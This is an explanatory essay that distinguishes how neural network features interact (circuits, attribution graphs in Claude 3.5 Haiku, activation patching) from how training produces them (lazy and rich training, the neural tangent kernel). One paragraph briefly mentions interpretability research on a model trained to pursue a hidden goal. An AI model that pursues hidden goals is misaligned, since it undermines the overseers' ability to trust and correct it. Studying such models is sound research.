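# How features arise during neural network training, and how this differs from how they interact

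## What is the difference between how a feature arises and how it interacts?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, and training sets them. Inside a trained network, researchers find features, which are internal quantities that track properties of the input, such as whether a photograph contains a wheel. Explaining how features interact means describing how existing features combine to produce an output, while explaining how they arise means describing how and why training produced them. People easily confuse the two because either explanation can seem to answer a question like "why does this network have a car detector?"

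### Weights, activations and training

A network computes in layers of simple units called neurons. In a typical image model, each neuron multiplies the outputs of neurons in the previous layer by adjustable constants called weights, adds up the products, and replaces a negative total with zero, an operation called ReLU. The result is the neuron's activation on that image. The activations of a whole layer form a vector, which is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations differ from one image to the next.

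Training usually starts from random weights. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs lie from the right answers on the training data, and gradient descent lowers the loss in small repeated steps:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

Here θₜ is all the weights at step t, and L is the loss. The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the minus sign moves the weights in the direction in which it falls fastest. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. With infinitely small steps, the rule becomes a differential equation called gradient flow, which is easier to analyse. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights from one point in training. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a run, including the starting weights.

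*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that an experimenter can write down the rule that governs training and record every weight, activation and gradient along the way. The paper argues that training is still hard to understand because the data, architecture and update rule, though all open to inspection, together produce a process with an enormous number of coupled, nonlinear parts.

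### One car detector

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. In mixed4c, a layer about two thirds of the way up, they found a neuron that responds to cars. Its inputs include wheel detectors and window detectors from earlier layers. The weights from the wheel detectors are positive towards the bottom of the image patch the neuron covers, and those from the window detectors are positive towards the top, so the neuron fires when windows appear above wheels.

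Olah and colleagues define a feature as a scalar function of the input, meaning one number per image, and claim that features correspond to directions. A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, and the simplest case is a single neuron. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them, such as the wheel detectors, the window detectors, the car detector and the weights between them. In slides from the same year, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) compares finding such circuits to reading a program whose variables have lost their definitions. The reader must work out that one variable means "is_wheel" before the line that computes "is_car" makes sense.

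How do the parts of the detector produce its response? Stripped of its spatial layout, the neuron computes something like

c = ReLU(a·w + b·g − d)

where w is the activation of a wheel detector, g that of a window detector, a and b are weights and d is a threshold. Take a = b = 1 and d = 1.5, numbers picked only for illustration. When wheel and window are both present at strength 1, the neuron's activation is 0.5. When only one of them is present, it is zero. That is an account of interaction in miniature, and it needs nothing except the finished weights.

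The formula for c doesn't explain why training produced the car neuron, but calculus offers a starting point. On one photograph, a step of gradient descent changes a, the weight from the wheel detector w to the car neuron c, by −η·(∂L/∂c)·w if the car neuron is active, and leaves it unchanged if the neuron is inactive. So the weight changes only on photographs where the wheel detector already responds, and in proportion to how much a change in the car neuron would alter the loss, which depends on all the layers above. Early in training, there may be no useful wheel detector and nothing in the layers above that uses information about cars. The final value of a is its random starting value plus the sum of many such changes, each computed while the rest of the network was in a different state. An account of how the feature formed has to explain that sum, and many different histories could produce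 the same total.

The way features interact at step t affects the gradient, which determines what the features will be at step t + 1. But one can fully describe how features interact without knowing how they arose. An experiment by Olah and colleagues illustrates this, though they ran it to test their understanding of another group of neurons in InceptionV1, which respond to curves. They set the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand, and the result behaved much like the trained original. Features interact in nearly the same way in both circuits, even though gradient descent produced only one of them.

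They also describe a dog-head circuit that handles left-facing and right-facing heads in separate, mutually inhibiting pathways across several layers, then merges them into neurons that respond to either. The network could have used a cruder detector for any jumble of eyes, fur and snout, and they are "somewhat surprised" that gradient descent could learn the better solution. Their surprise is reasonable, because their description covers what the pathways do but not why training produced them.

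In the layer after mixed4c, the car feature is spread across a number of neurons that mainly respond to other things, especially dogs, and no neuron is dedicated to cars. This is an example of superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not quite perpendicular. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two seldom appear in the same picture.

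Olah and colleagues suggest that superposition occurs because it saves neurons for more important tasks. They reasonably note that a clean car neuron exists one layer earlier, which counts against the idea that the network could not separate cars from dogs. But the benefit of superposition does not explain how it formed. Gradient descent responds to the slope of the loss at the current weights, so it can reach a more economical arrangement only if a path of decreasing loss leads there. An explanation of how superposition formed would need to show that such a path existed.

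### Two senses of "feature"

So far "feature" has meant what it means in mechanistic interpretability, the study of neural networks' internal computations, mostly after training. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that even in this field, researchers sometimes use the word for an internal component, such as a neuron or a direction, and sometimes for the property of the input that the component tracks. Borrowing terms from philosophy, they call the component the vehicle and the property the content. The distinction matters when we ask how a feature arises. The wheel neuron existed as a vehicle before training began, because it is part of the architecture, but it acquired its content during training, when it came to track wheels.

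It is also unsettled whether every feature is a direction with a nameable meaning. The claim that networks represent features as directions is usually called *the linear representation hypothesis*. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, separates a weak form of this claim (many features are directions) from a strong one (all or nearly all are). It accepts the weak form as well supported but doubts the strong one. A network might contain something like a program's loop counter, a variable that has a definite role in the computation but corresponds to nothing in the input. Or it might carry out a computation through many small dispositions that never add up to one explicit variable. Circuits would then come first and features would be at most a by-product of them, so a feature-by-feature account of how such a network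 formed would start in the wrong place.

Learning theorists use the word differently. Write h(x; θ) for the vector of hidden activations on input x when the weights are θ. In learning theory, a network learns features when h(x; θ) moves appreciably away from h(x; θ₀), its value at the start of training. Simon and colleagues say that the definition of feature learning is much debated, but that everyone agrees on this as a minimum. The definition does not refer to what the activations represent, whether wheels or anything else. Training can fail to meet it, because very wide networks under certain settings can fit their training data while their hidden activations barely change. Theorists call such training lazy, and call it rich when the hidden activations change substantially.

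Neither sense implies the other. Suppose training only applied a single rotation to all of a hidden layer's activation vectors. Every vector would move, but any property readable along some direction before training would be readable along a rotated direction afterwards, so no new content would appear. Suppose instead that the hidden layer stayed frozen at its random starting weights. By the theorist's standard, it would have learned no features. But with enough random neurons, some weighted combination of them may track wheels quite well, and an interpretability researcher who found that direction could reasonably call it a wheel feature.

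Nobody has closed the gap with a better definition, partly because meaningful properties are hard to define mathematically. Simon and colleagues give the example of writing a formula that separates dogs from cats by their pixels, which is so difficult that people train networks to do the job. Without a formula for "wheel", it is unclear what a theorem about when a wheel detector forms would be about. Interpretability researchers also have no agreed way to count features. One popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, is an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Williams and colleagues explain that it yields coarser or finer features depending on the experimenter's settings, and that no principle determines which set is right. They doubt that a single correct decomposition exists and would judge each one by how useful it is for a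 given purpose.

If they are right, the answer to "when did this feature arise?" also depends on that choice. A broad "vehicle" feature and a narrow "sports car" feature could arise at different times in the same training run. Simon and colleagues list formally defining features, and connecting that definition to lazy and rich training, among the open problems of their field.

### Constitutive and etiological explanation

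A distinction from the philosophy of science fits the car detector well. In *Causal and constitutive explanation compared*, Ylikoski introduces it with three questions about a glass: how it became fragile, what makes it fragile, and why it broke. What makes the glass fragile is its molecules and the current bonds between them. Ylikoski calls this a constitutive explanation because it explains a system's capacity by the system's parts and their organisation. An etiological explanation gives the causal history instead, so it would describe how the glass became fragile when it was manufactured. "Why is the glass fragile?" can be a request for either explanation, and Ylikoski argues that it is a category mistake to give one when the other was requested.

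The terms go back to the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who in 1984 separated the two aspects of explanation but worked out only the etiological one. Carl Craver and other philosophers of mechanism developed the constitutive side, most fully in Craver's 2007 book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, Craver counts something as a working part of a mechanism if intervening on the part changes what the whole does, and intervening on what the whole does changes the part. Critics have objected that this test is at best a guide to evidence, not a definition. The wheel detector would pass the test. Silencing it (known as ablation) should reduce the car neuron's response to cars, and making the car neuron respond by showing the network a car also activates the wheel detector. Williams and colleagues hold that interpretability researchers seek this kind of mechanistic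 explanation.

Accounts of formation and accounts of interaction are both causal. Activity in a wheel detector causes activity in a car detector in a later layer, and a constitutive explanation describes this internal causal structure. Ylikoski's remaining question, why the glass broke, corresponds to asking why the car neuron fired on a particular photograph. The answer cites a triggering event, the arrival of the photograph, so it is also etiological, though it is not about training. An account of formation differs from both because it gives the causal history of the capacity itself. An example in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science is closer to a trained network than the glass is. Explaining how people develop the ability to form memories of episodes in their lives involves the growth of certain brain regions and interactions between parent and child, while explaining how they encode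 such a memory involves the components of the finished system.

Learning is harder to explain because the parts of the system help to cause its next state. For this reason, Ylikoski treats developmental explanation separately, as a combination of causal and constitutive dependencies, and uses gene knockouts as an example. Studying an animal that has lacked a gene since conception doesn't show what the gene does in a normal adult, because the rest of the animal developed without it. Networks can likewise be altered either after training or from the start. Ablating the wheel detectors after training shows what the car detector depends on now. To learn what its formation depends on, we can train a new network on photographs with every wheel painted out. That network might well still develop a good car detector, based on windows and headlights.

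In 1961, the biologist Ernst Mayr drew a similar distinction between proximate and ultimate causes. His example was a warbler that left New Hampshire one night in late August. The proximate causes were shortening days and a sudden drop in temperature, which acted on the bird's physiology. The ultimate causes were evolutionary, since warblers that stayed for the winter would have starved, and selection had favored migration. The parallel with networks is loose because selection acts on populations over generations, whereas gradient descent alters a single network. Training therefore resembles the development of one animal, which Mayr counted among the proximate causes, as much as it resembles the evolution of a species.

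### A biology and a physics of deep learning

Simon and colleagues make the most explicit recent attempt to divide the work between interpretability and a mathematical theory of training, which they argue is taking shape and call learning mechanics. They propose that interpretability should be the biology of deep learning and learning mechanics its physics. Interpretability researchers find features and circuits and explain what they mean, mostly in qualitative terms. Learning mechanics would start from the update rule and derive quantitative predictions about training, hidden representations and performance.

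They remark that interpretability researchers have generally prioritized describing which mechanisms trained networks contain, and that much work remains on how and why those mechanisms form, though they list some interpretability studies that do follow circuits through training. They hope learning mechanics can explain these structures through the process that produces them, as the theory of evolution does in biology. They also want it to establish when the field's working assumptions hold, such as that features are directions and that each is active on only a small share of inputs. Interpretability would in turn give theorists specific phenomena to explain.

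In an interview published with the paper by Imbue, an AI company that supports the work, Simon argues that both levels are needed. He says quantum physics alone is unlikely to explain thought, but nobody could explain why neurons fire without atomic physics. Kunin adds that an engineer designs a bridge directly, while a network's designer chooses the data, architecture and learning rule, and the resulting process produces the network.

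The proposal is a research programme, written by people who work on it, and its firmest results concern simplified cases such as networks without nonlinearities or networks of infinite width. It also works at a different scale from individual features, and better mathematics may not change that. Learning mechanics, as its proponents describe it, aims mainly at coarse aggregate statistics, and they grant that it will be too low-level to settle questions of meaning on its own. It might one day predict how fast a layer's activations move away from their starting values, or which statistical patterns in the photographs a network learns first. To connect those predictions to a neuron in mixed4c that responds to windows above wheels, someone would still have to identify which of the patterns is a car.

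## What does an account of feature interaction explain?

The best accounts of feature interaction predict how a network's output would change if someone altered an intermediate feature. InceptionV1's car detector was an easy case because the wheel and car features were both single neurons, connected by ordinary weights. Most recent work studies language models, whose features are usually directions spread over many neurons, so researchers have to calculate the weight between two features before they can interpret it.

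### The weight between two features

A transformer, the standard kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back. Attention layers copy information from earlier positions to later ones, while multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) use layers of neurons to process the information at each position separately.

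Suppose an upstream feature i has the activation aᵢ and adds aᵢ times its output vector dᵢ to the residual stream. A downstream feature j has an input vector eⱼ, and whether it activates depends on the dot product of eⱼ with the whole stream. Because the stream is a sum, that dot product is also a sum, and feature i's share of it is

aᵢ (eⱼ · dᵢ)

So eⱼ · dᵢ is the weight from i to j, the direct linear effect of one unit of feature i on feature j's input. If aᵢ is 2 and eⱼ · dᵢ is 0.5, feature i adds 1 to that input. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) call such numbers virtual weights. No single parameter stores them, but they can be computed from the trained weights and are the same for every text.

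The actual effect of i on j varies with the text, partly because of nonlinearities. Feature j activates only if its total input passes a threshold, so an extra 1 from feature i may determine whether j activates or may make no difference, depending on what else is active. Most transformers also rescale the stream between layers by a factor that depends on its overall size. And feature i can affect j indirectly, by activating other features in between.

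Attention lets a feature at one position affect a feature at another. An attention layer contains several heads, each of which gives every earlier position a weight α and transforms what it copies by a matrix W. Feature i's contribution through one head is α aᵢ (eⱼ · W dᵢ). W is the same for every text, but α depends on how well a vector computed at the receiving position (the query) matches one computed at the sending position (the key), so features at both positions jointly determine it. Explaining what a head copies is therefore much easier than explaining why it copies from a particular position.

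### Interference

In superposition, feature directions overlap, so the dot product that reads one feature also includes contributions from other active features. Suppose each feature's input and output vectors are the same unit vector, and two features have a cosine of 0.3. When the first is active at strength 1 and the second is absent, the second still gets a false reading of 0.3. A threshold of 0.4 removes it. But if two features are active at strength 1, each with a cosine of 0.3 to the absent feature, their contributions add up to 0.6 and pass the threshold. Later layers then receive a signal for something that isn't in the text. A threshold of 0.7 would block this signal, but it would also block the feature when it is present at strength 0.6.

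Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found the same problem in the weights of a trained one-layer transformer. When the model has reached "IN" in the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the correct next token is "E", but the largest direct weight from "IN" promotes "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training set. Other contributions outweigh it, so it does little harm. But someone who sorted the weights by size to see what the model had learned about "IN" would find a meaningless one first.

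The same researchers expanded the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights and measured how much each one affected the output. Removing the least effective 70 percent raised the loss, which was about 3.3 at the end of training, by only 0.01. This is encouraging, but roughly 100 million connections remain in a one-layer model, and nearly half of a random sample of all the weights were helpful on average. Ameisen and his colleagues had already found that features that are never active together can have large weights between them. This is a good reason to study one text at a time, because only the features active on that text can contribute.

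### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether a particular part of the network matters on a particular text. Take the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and a second prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. The procedure is:

1. Run the model on the Oakland prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Dallas prompt and record how strongly it favours "Sacramento" over "Austin".
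3. Run the Dallas prompt again, but at one layer and token position, replace the activations with those saved from the Oakland run. Let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Measure how far the output has moved towards the Oakland answer.

A common measure is the difference between the model's raw scores for the two answers. Suppose that Sacramento's score minus Austin's is −4 on the Dallas prompt, +4 on the Oakland prompt and +2 after patching. Patching has then moved the difference by 6 of the 8 points between the two prompts, or 75 percent. Repeating the test at every layer and position shows where the relevant information is.

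The map depends on the choice of prompts. The Dallas and Oakland prompts differ only in the city, so patching between them can't reveal the parts of the model that register the request for a capital, because those parts behave much the same in both runs. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which the results of patching changed with how researchers altered the input and which measure they used. It also cites evidence that later components can partly compensate when researchers ablate an attention head, so a small effect doesn't prove that the head wasn't contributing.

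Their more basic point is that showing a layer is causally relevant does not identify its causal role. If patching one layer changes the model's answer from Austin to Sacramento, that layer might represent the city in the prompt, the state or the answer itself, since the output would change in the same way in all three cases.

### An attribution graph for Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines the role of each part of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in October 2024. One question is whether the model, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, first works out that Dallas is in Texas or recalls a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. Both methods give the answer "Austin", so the output alone can't show which one the model uses.

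The first step was to train a cross-layer transcoder, an auxiliary network whose 30 million features stand in for the neurons in the model's MLPs. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and adds its output at that layer and later ones. Training pushes most features to be inactive on any given token, which makes the active ones easier to label.

For the Dallas prompt, the researchers then built a "local replacement model". They fixed the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values from the original run, and added error nodes that supply the difference between the transcoder's output and the original MLPs' output. This model matches the original exactly on this prompt, but the match is not evidence that the transcoder is right. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the subject, explains that the match is exact only because the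 error nodes supply whatever the transcoder misses.

With everything else fixed, each feature's input is a linear sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error nodes. Each contribution becomes an arrow in the graph. The arrow's strength is the source's activation times the weight between source and target, which includes any route through the fixed attention. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers discard those with little influence on the output. Ameisen and his colleagues report that pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the explained behaviour. The researchers then group features with related meanings by hand.

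In the final graph, features for Dallas promote features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" promote others that favour naming some capital city. The Texas and capital-naming features then promote features that favour saying "Austin". The model also has a shortcut that bypasses Texas, so it reaches the answer both through Texas and directly.

This was still a hypothesis about Haiku, since the graph describes the replacement model. The researchers tested it by altering the features' activity in Haiku itself. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When the researchers inhibited the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals. In a test close to activation patching on a group of features, they inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt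 and activated the California features they had found with the Oakland prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". These tests support a more specific claim than patching a whole layer could, that one group of features represents the state and another represents the request for its capital.

The result doesn't seem unique to Haiku. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report on the website Neuronpedia that Google's much smaller Gemma-2-2B has both a route through Texas and a shortcut.

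An account of interaction can also explain why a computation needs an intermediate step. Ameisen and his colleagues consider a feature that should activate whenever two numbers sum to 5. Suppose it gets its input directly from features for the two numbers, so that its total input is f(x) + g(y), and it activates above a threshold T. To respond to 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it needs f(1) + g(4) > T and f(2) + g(3) > T. Adding these and regrouping the terms gives

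[f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)] > 2T

At least one of the bracketed sums must then exceed T, so the feature would wrongly respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. In Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, the researchers found the kind of intermediate feature that solves this problem. One such feature responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. A separate route estimates the size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95, so the tens digit stayed the same. The 8 matches the last digit of 9 + 9, but they warn against reading much into that, because suppressing the final 9 gave 91 rather than the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

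### How often the graphs work

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The Dallas graph and the other published cases are selected successes, so they show what the method can achieve rather than its typical result. Lindsey and colleagues say that even these cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

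Fixed attention accounts for some of the failures. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer, "B", to a feature active on the correct option, but didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because that step ran through attention. Error nodes can limit what a graph explains just as much. On a request for malware written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

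Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more systematically by ablating features one at a time and comparing the effect on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good but far from perfect. In another test, they made the same change to the original model and to its local replacement. The effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. This is a serious weakness in a method meant to trace long chains of steps.

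The intervention method also guarantees some of the apparent confirmation. It holds activity fixed up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer have to agree with the graph. Lindsey's team therefore puts most weight on changes in the model's output, which is sensible because the method doesn't guarantee them.

Later work has addressed several of these weaknesses. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns by interactions between features and adds these interactions to the graphs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) divides the space where queries and keys are compared into a few interpretable parts, and attributes high attention to features that align within them. *ADAG* (2026) automates the grouping and labelling that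 Lindsey's team did by hand. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends circuit tracing to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step.

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learns which components matter for a task, and reports improvements of 45.9 to 343 percent over the next-best method on tests of locating circuits. That is a large gain, but locating the components is the easier half of the problem, and someone still has to work out what they do.

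### More than one way to divide a network into features

Williams and colleagues raise a more fundamental objection. They doubt that a single correct division into features exists. Suppose a layer with two neurons has the activation vector (1, 1). We could describe it as two features, along (1, 0) and (0, 1), each active at strength 1, or as one feature along the diagonal, active at strength √2. Both descriptions reproduce the vector exactly. If the two parts usually occur together, an auxiliary network trained to use few features at a time will tend to learn the single diagonal feature, but that results from how researchers trained it.

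The problem also arises in practice. Ameisen's team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during", and found no feature active on all twelve. Their transcoder had divided what looks like one feature into several narrower ones, and larger transcoders tended to divide more finely. Arithmetic is a harder case. Other researchers, cited by the Neuronpedia collaboration, have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Transcoders instead produce features for particular combinations of digits, and the collaboration suspects that transcoders can break up geometric structures in the original model.

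*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that behaviour can't settle such disputes. We judge a transcoder by whether its outputs match the original's, so two mechanisms that produce the same outputs in every test count as equally faithful, even if the original contains nothing like one of them.

Researchers can test the two descriptions by intervening on the network as well as observing it. In the two-neuron example, they can remove one part of (1, 1) and leave the other. If the parts affect later layers separately, only one of those effects should disappear, which the two-feature description predicts better. If later layers respond only when both parts are present, the whole effect should disappear, and the single diagonal feature is the more useful description. Hu and his colleagues recommend experiments like this, where competing accounts make different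 predictions.

The reply is partly right in the Dallas case. The features that researchers swapped belong to the transcoder, but Haiku's own answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, so the swapped directions do affect Haiku. The swap doesn't show that they are the model's own units. One of the "Texas" features, for example, responds mainly to Texan law and government, and a different transcoder might divide Texas in another way and pass the same test. The experiments are therefore good evidence that something representing the state comes between Dallas and Austin, but much weaker evidence for any particular list of features.

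### What a complete wiring diagram would leave unanswered

If researchers overcame all these difficulties and produced a complete wiring diagram of Haiku, with every feature, every weight and a full explanation of attention, they could predict its output on any text and the result of any intervention. They still wouldn't know why its features exist. For example, the diagram would show both Haiku's route through Texas and the shortcut that skips it, but wouldn't explain why training produced both. Likewise, the argument about sums shows that addition needs some intermediate step, but not how gradient descent arrived at the one Haiku uses.

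The diagram also wouldn't explain why the features are arranged as they are. If it showed that two features have a cosine of 0.3, we could work out how much they interfere, but not why they overlap. They might overlap because they seldom occur together, because they have related meanings, or because of the random starting weights.

Researchers sometimes use the way features interact to infer how they arose. Lindsey's team studied a model trained to pursue a hidden goal, and found that features related to the goal were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant. They suggest that the link between these features and such conversations most likely formed during fine-tuning, the later stage of training in which the model learned the goal. This is plausible, but confirming it would require checkpoints from before and after fine-tuning.

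The diagram also would not show whether another training run would have produced the same features. It describes one set of weights, and a model trained with a different seed might give the same answers using different circuits. To find out whether the route through Texas is a typical result of training or an accident of one run, researchers would have to train more models and look for it in each.

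## When does training change features, and which arise first?

In lazy training, a network fits its data while its hidden features hardly change. This is possible because the output depends on so many weights that tiny changes to all of them can add up to a large effect. The final features are nearly the same as those the random starting weights produced, so there is little feature formation to explain. Rich training does change the features, and for some simple networks theorists can calculate which ones arise first.

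### A network with two weights

The smallest useful example has one hidden neuron and no ReLU. The neuron's activation on input x is wx, and the network's output is

f(x) = α(aw − 1)x

where a and w are weights and α is a fixed number that scales the output. Both weights start at 1, so the output starts at zero. Suppose the only training example is x = 1, with a target of 1. The weights start equal and receive equal gradients, so they stay equal, and training ends when α(w² − 1) = 1. That gives w = √(1 + 1/α).

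Each weight grows from 1 to 1.414 (41 percent) with α = 1, but only to 1.005 (0.5 percent) with α = 100. The hidden activation changes a lot in the first network and barely changes in the second, although both fit the example perfectly.

Since the weights of the second network move so little, a straight-line approximation describes its training well. Linearisation replaces a network with its tangent at the starting weights θ₀:

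f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

If both weights have grown by δ, the output at x = 1 is α(2δ + δ²), while the linearised output is 2αδ. Linearisation therefore leaves out αδ². At the end of training, this term makes up 17 percent of the output when α = 1, but 0.25 percent when α = 100.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, point out that any smooth model follows its linearisation at first. They call training lazy when the two stay close until training stops. For a squared-error loss, they show that this happens when the following number is far below 1:

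κ = (distance from starting output to target) × curvature / slope²

The slope is the size of the output's first derivative with respect to the weights, and the curvature is the size of its second derivative. With a steep slope, small steps are enough to reach the target, and with low curvature, the slope hardly changes on the way. In the two-weight network, the distance is 1, the curvature is α and the slope squared is 2α², so κ = 1/(2α), which is 0.5 when α = 1 and 0.005 when α = 100.

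Chizat and his co-authors conclude from this argument that almost any model, not only a neural network, will train lazily if its output starts near zero and the experimenter multiplies that output by a large enough number.

### The neural tangent kernel

Lazy training has a convenient mathematical description. Suppose gradient descent takes one step on a training example x′ with target y′, using the loss ½(f(x′) − y′)². The step also changes the output on every other input x, by approximately

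Δf(x) ≈ −η (f(x′) − y′) K(x, x′)

where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′). The function K is the neural tangent kernel, and it measures how much training on one input affects the output on another. If two photographs have gradients that point in similar directions, correcting the network's answer on one shifts its answer on the other the same way. If the gradients are perpendicular, correcting one answer leaves the other alone.

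The kernel generally changes as the weights change. In lazy training it stays close to its starting value, and the network behaves like a linear regression on the entries of ∇f(x; θ₀). These entries are fixed, usually nonlinear functions of the input, so a lazy network can still fit complicated data, but training only changes how the network combines them.

The derivative of the output with respect to an output weight is, up to a constant factor, the activation of the hidden neuron that the weight multiplies. So if the output's gradient with respect to the weights stays fixed, the last hidden layer's activations do too. In the two-weight network, the kernel is α²(a² + w²)xx′. It doubles during training when α = 1 and grows by 1 percent when α = 100.

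Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced the neural tangent kernel in 2018 and proved that it stays constant during training in an infinitely wide network with the usual scaling of the starting weights. This made feature learning harder to explain, because engineers were finding that wider networks worked better.

### How wide networks keep learning features

The difficulty comes from how the network adds up the contributions of its n hidden neurons. A common choice is to divide the sum by √n. At the start of training, the contributions are random and mostly cancel, so their sum is typically about √n in size, and dividing by √n keeps the initial output from growing with n.

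Training, however, can change all the neurons' contributions in whichever direction reduces the loss, rather than at random. If each contribution changes by δ, the output changes by nδ/√n, or √n·δ. Changing the output by 1 takes δ = 0.01 in a network with 10,000 hidden neurons, and only 0.001 in a network with a million. As n goes to infinity, the change needed in each neuron's contribution goes to zero.

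If we divide the sum by n instead, the output changes by nδ/n = δ, so each contribution has to change by about 1 however wide the network is. Each neuron's gradient is also smaller under this scaling, so the learning rate has to increase with width to keep training from slowing down.

Simon and colleagues recount how several groups found this alternative for networks with one hidden layer, and how others extended it to networks of any depth. The resulting rules are called the maximal update parameterization. They specify how quantities such as the starting weights and learning rates should change with width, so that hidden features keep changing appreciably even in very wide networks. They don't determine which features a network learns. Engineers also use such rules to carry settings tuned on a small network over to a large one.

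The amount of feature learning therefore depends partly on scaling, and two networks with the same architecture and data can learn features to very different degrees. Chizat and colleagues demonstrated this by training "student" networks to imitate a small "teacher" network with three hidden neurons. In one pair of runs, the student had 20 hidden neurons and trained on 15 two-dimensional examples. When the starting weights were small, the student's neurons moved until they pointed in the teacher's three directions, but when the starting weights were large, they hardly moved. Both students reached nearly zero training loss, so the loss alone couldn't distinguish the student that had learned the teacher's features from the one that hadn't.

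The difference did show up on new data. In a 100-dimensional version with 1,000 training examples, the student's test error rose with the size of the starting weights.

They also trained two image classifiers, VGG-11 and a ResNet, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With normal training, VGG-11 classified 89.7 percent of the test images correctly and the ResNet 91.0 percent. When they made training lazy by multiplying the output by ten million, accuracy fell to 61.7 percent for VGG-11 and 56.7 percent for the ResNet.

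These figures probably overstate how much accuracy is lost by keeping features fixed. The lazy networks reached only 61 and 55 percent on their own training images, so they failed to fit even the training data well, which the researchers attribute to a badly conditioned linear problem. Other methods with fixed features had scored 82.3 and 84.2 percent on the same test, and a specially designed linearised network had reached 77.4 percent. The set-ups differ, but the loss from not learning features on this task may be closer to 10 percentage points than 30. That is still a substantial loss, and it makes lazy training an unlikely explanation for the success of image classifiers.

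### Is fine-tuning lazy?

Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained language model that already has many useful features, so the model might need only small changes to learn a new task. If fine-tuning is nearly lazy, most of the features in the fine-tuned model date from pretraining, and fine-tuning only changed how the model uses them.

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this on RoBERTa-base, a model trained to fill in missing words. They used 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class, and phrased each as a blank to fill in. For example, they could add a sentence with a missing word after a film review, and the model would classify the review by choosing "great" or "terrible" to fill the blank.

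One study compared ordinary fine-tuning with regression on the tangent kernel at the pretrained weights, which keeps the features fixed. The kernel came close to fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks. On film reviews with 16 examples per class, fine-tuning by plain gradient descent scored 89.0 percent and the kernel scored 88.3. The gap was much larger on sorting questions by type, where fine-tuning scored 80.3 percent and the kernel 56.0.

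The kernel and fine-tuning could reach similar accuracy in different ways, so a good score for the kernel doesn't prove that fine-tuning was lazy. The researchers therefore also checked whether the linearised model accounted for at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and whether the kernel's average relative change stayed below 2. Eight tasks consistently met all their criteria.

The phrasing of a task greatly affected how closely the kernel matched fine-tuning. On some tasks, the kernel trailed by 3 percentage points when the task was phrased as a blank to fill in, and by up to 16 when it wasn't. Malladi and colleagues attribute this to how closely the task resembles pretraining. If the model can already nearly solve the task, its errors are small and it needs only small changes. The question-sorting task, where the kernel did badly, used only a colon as its prompt, which gave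 the model little information about the task.

However, their thresholds are generous. They chose them by hand and urge readers to look at the underlying numbers. The two-weight network with α = 1 would pass comparable tests, because linearisation accounts for 83 percent of its change in output and its kernel doubles, a relative change of 1. Yet its hidden activation grows by 41 percent. So a network can show "kernel behaviour" in these experiments even if its features change considerably.

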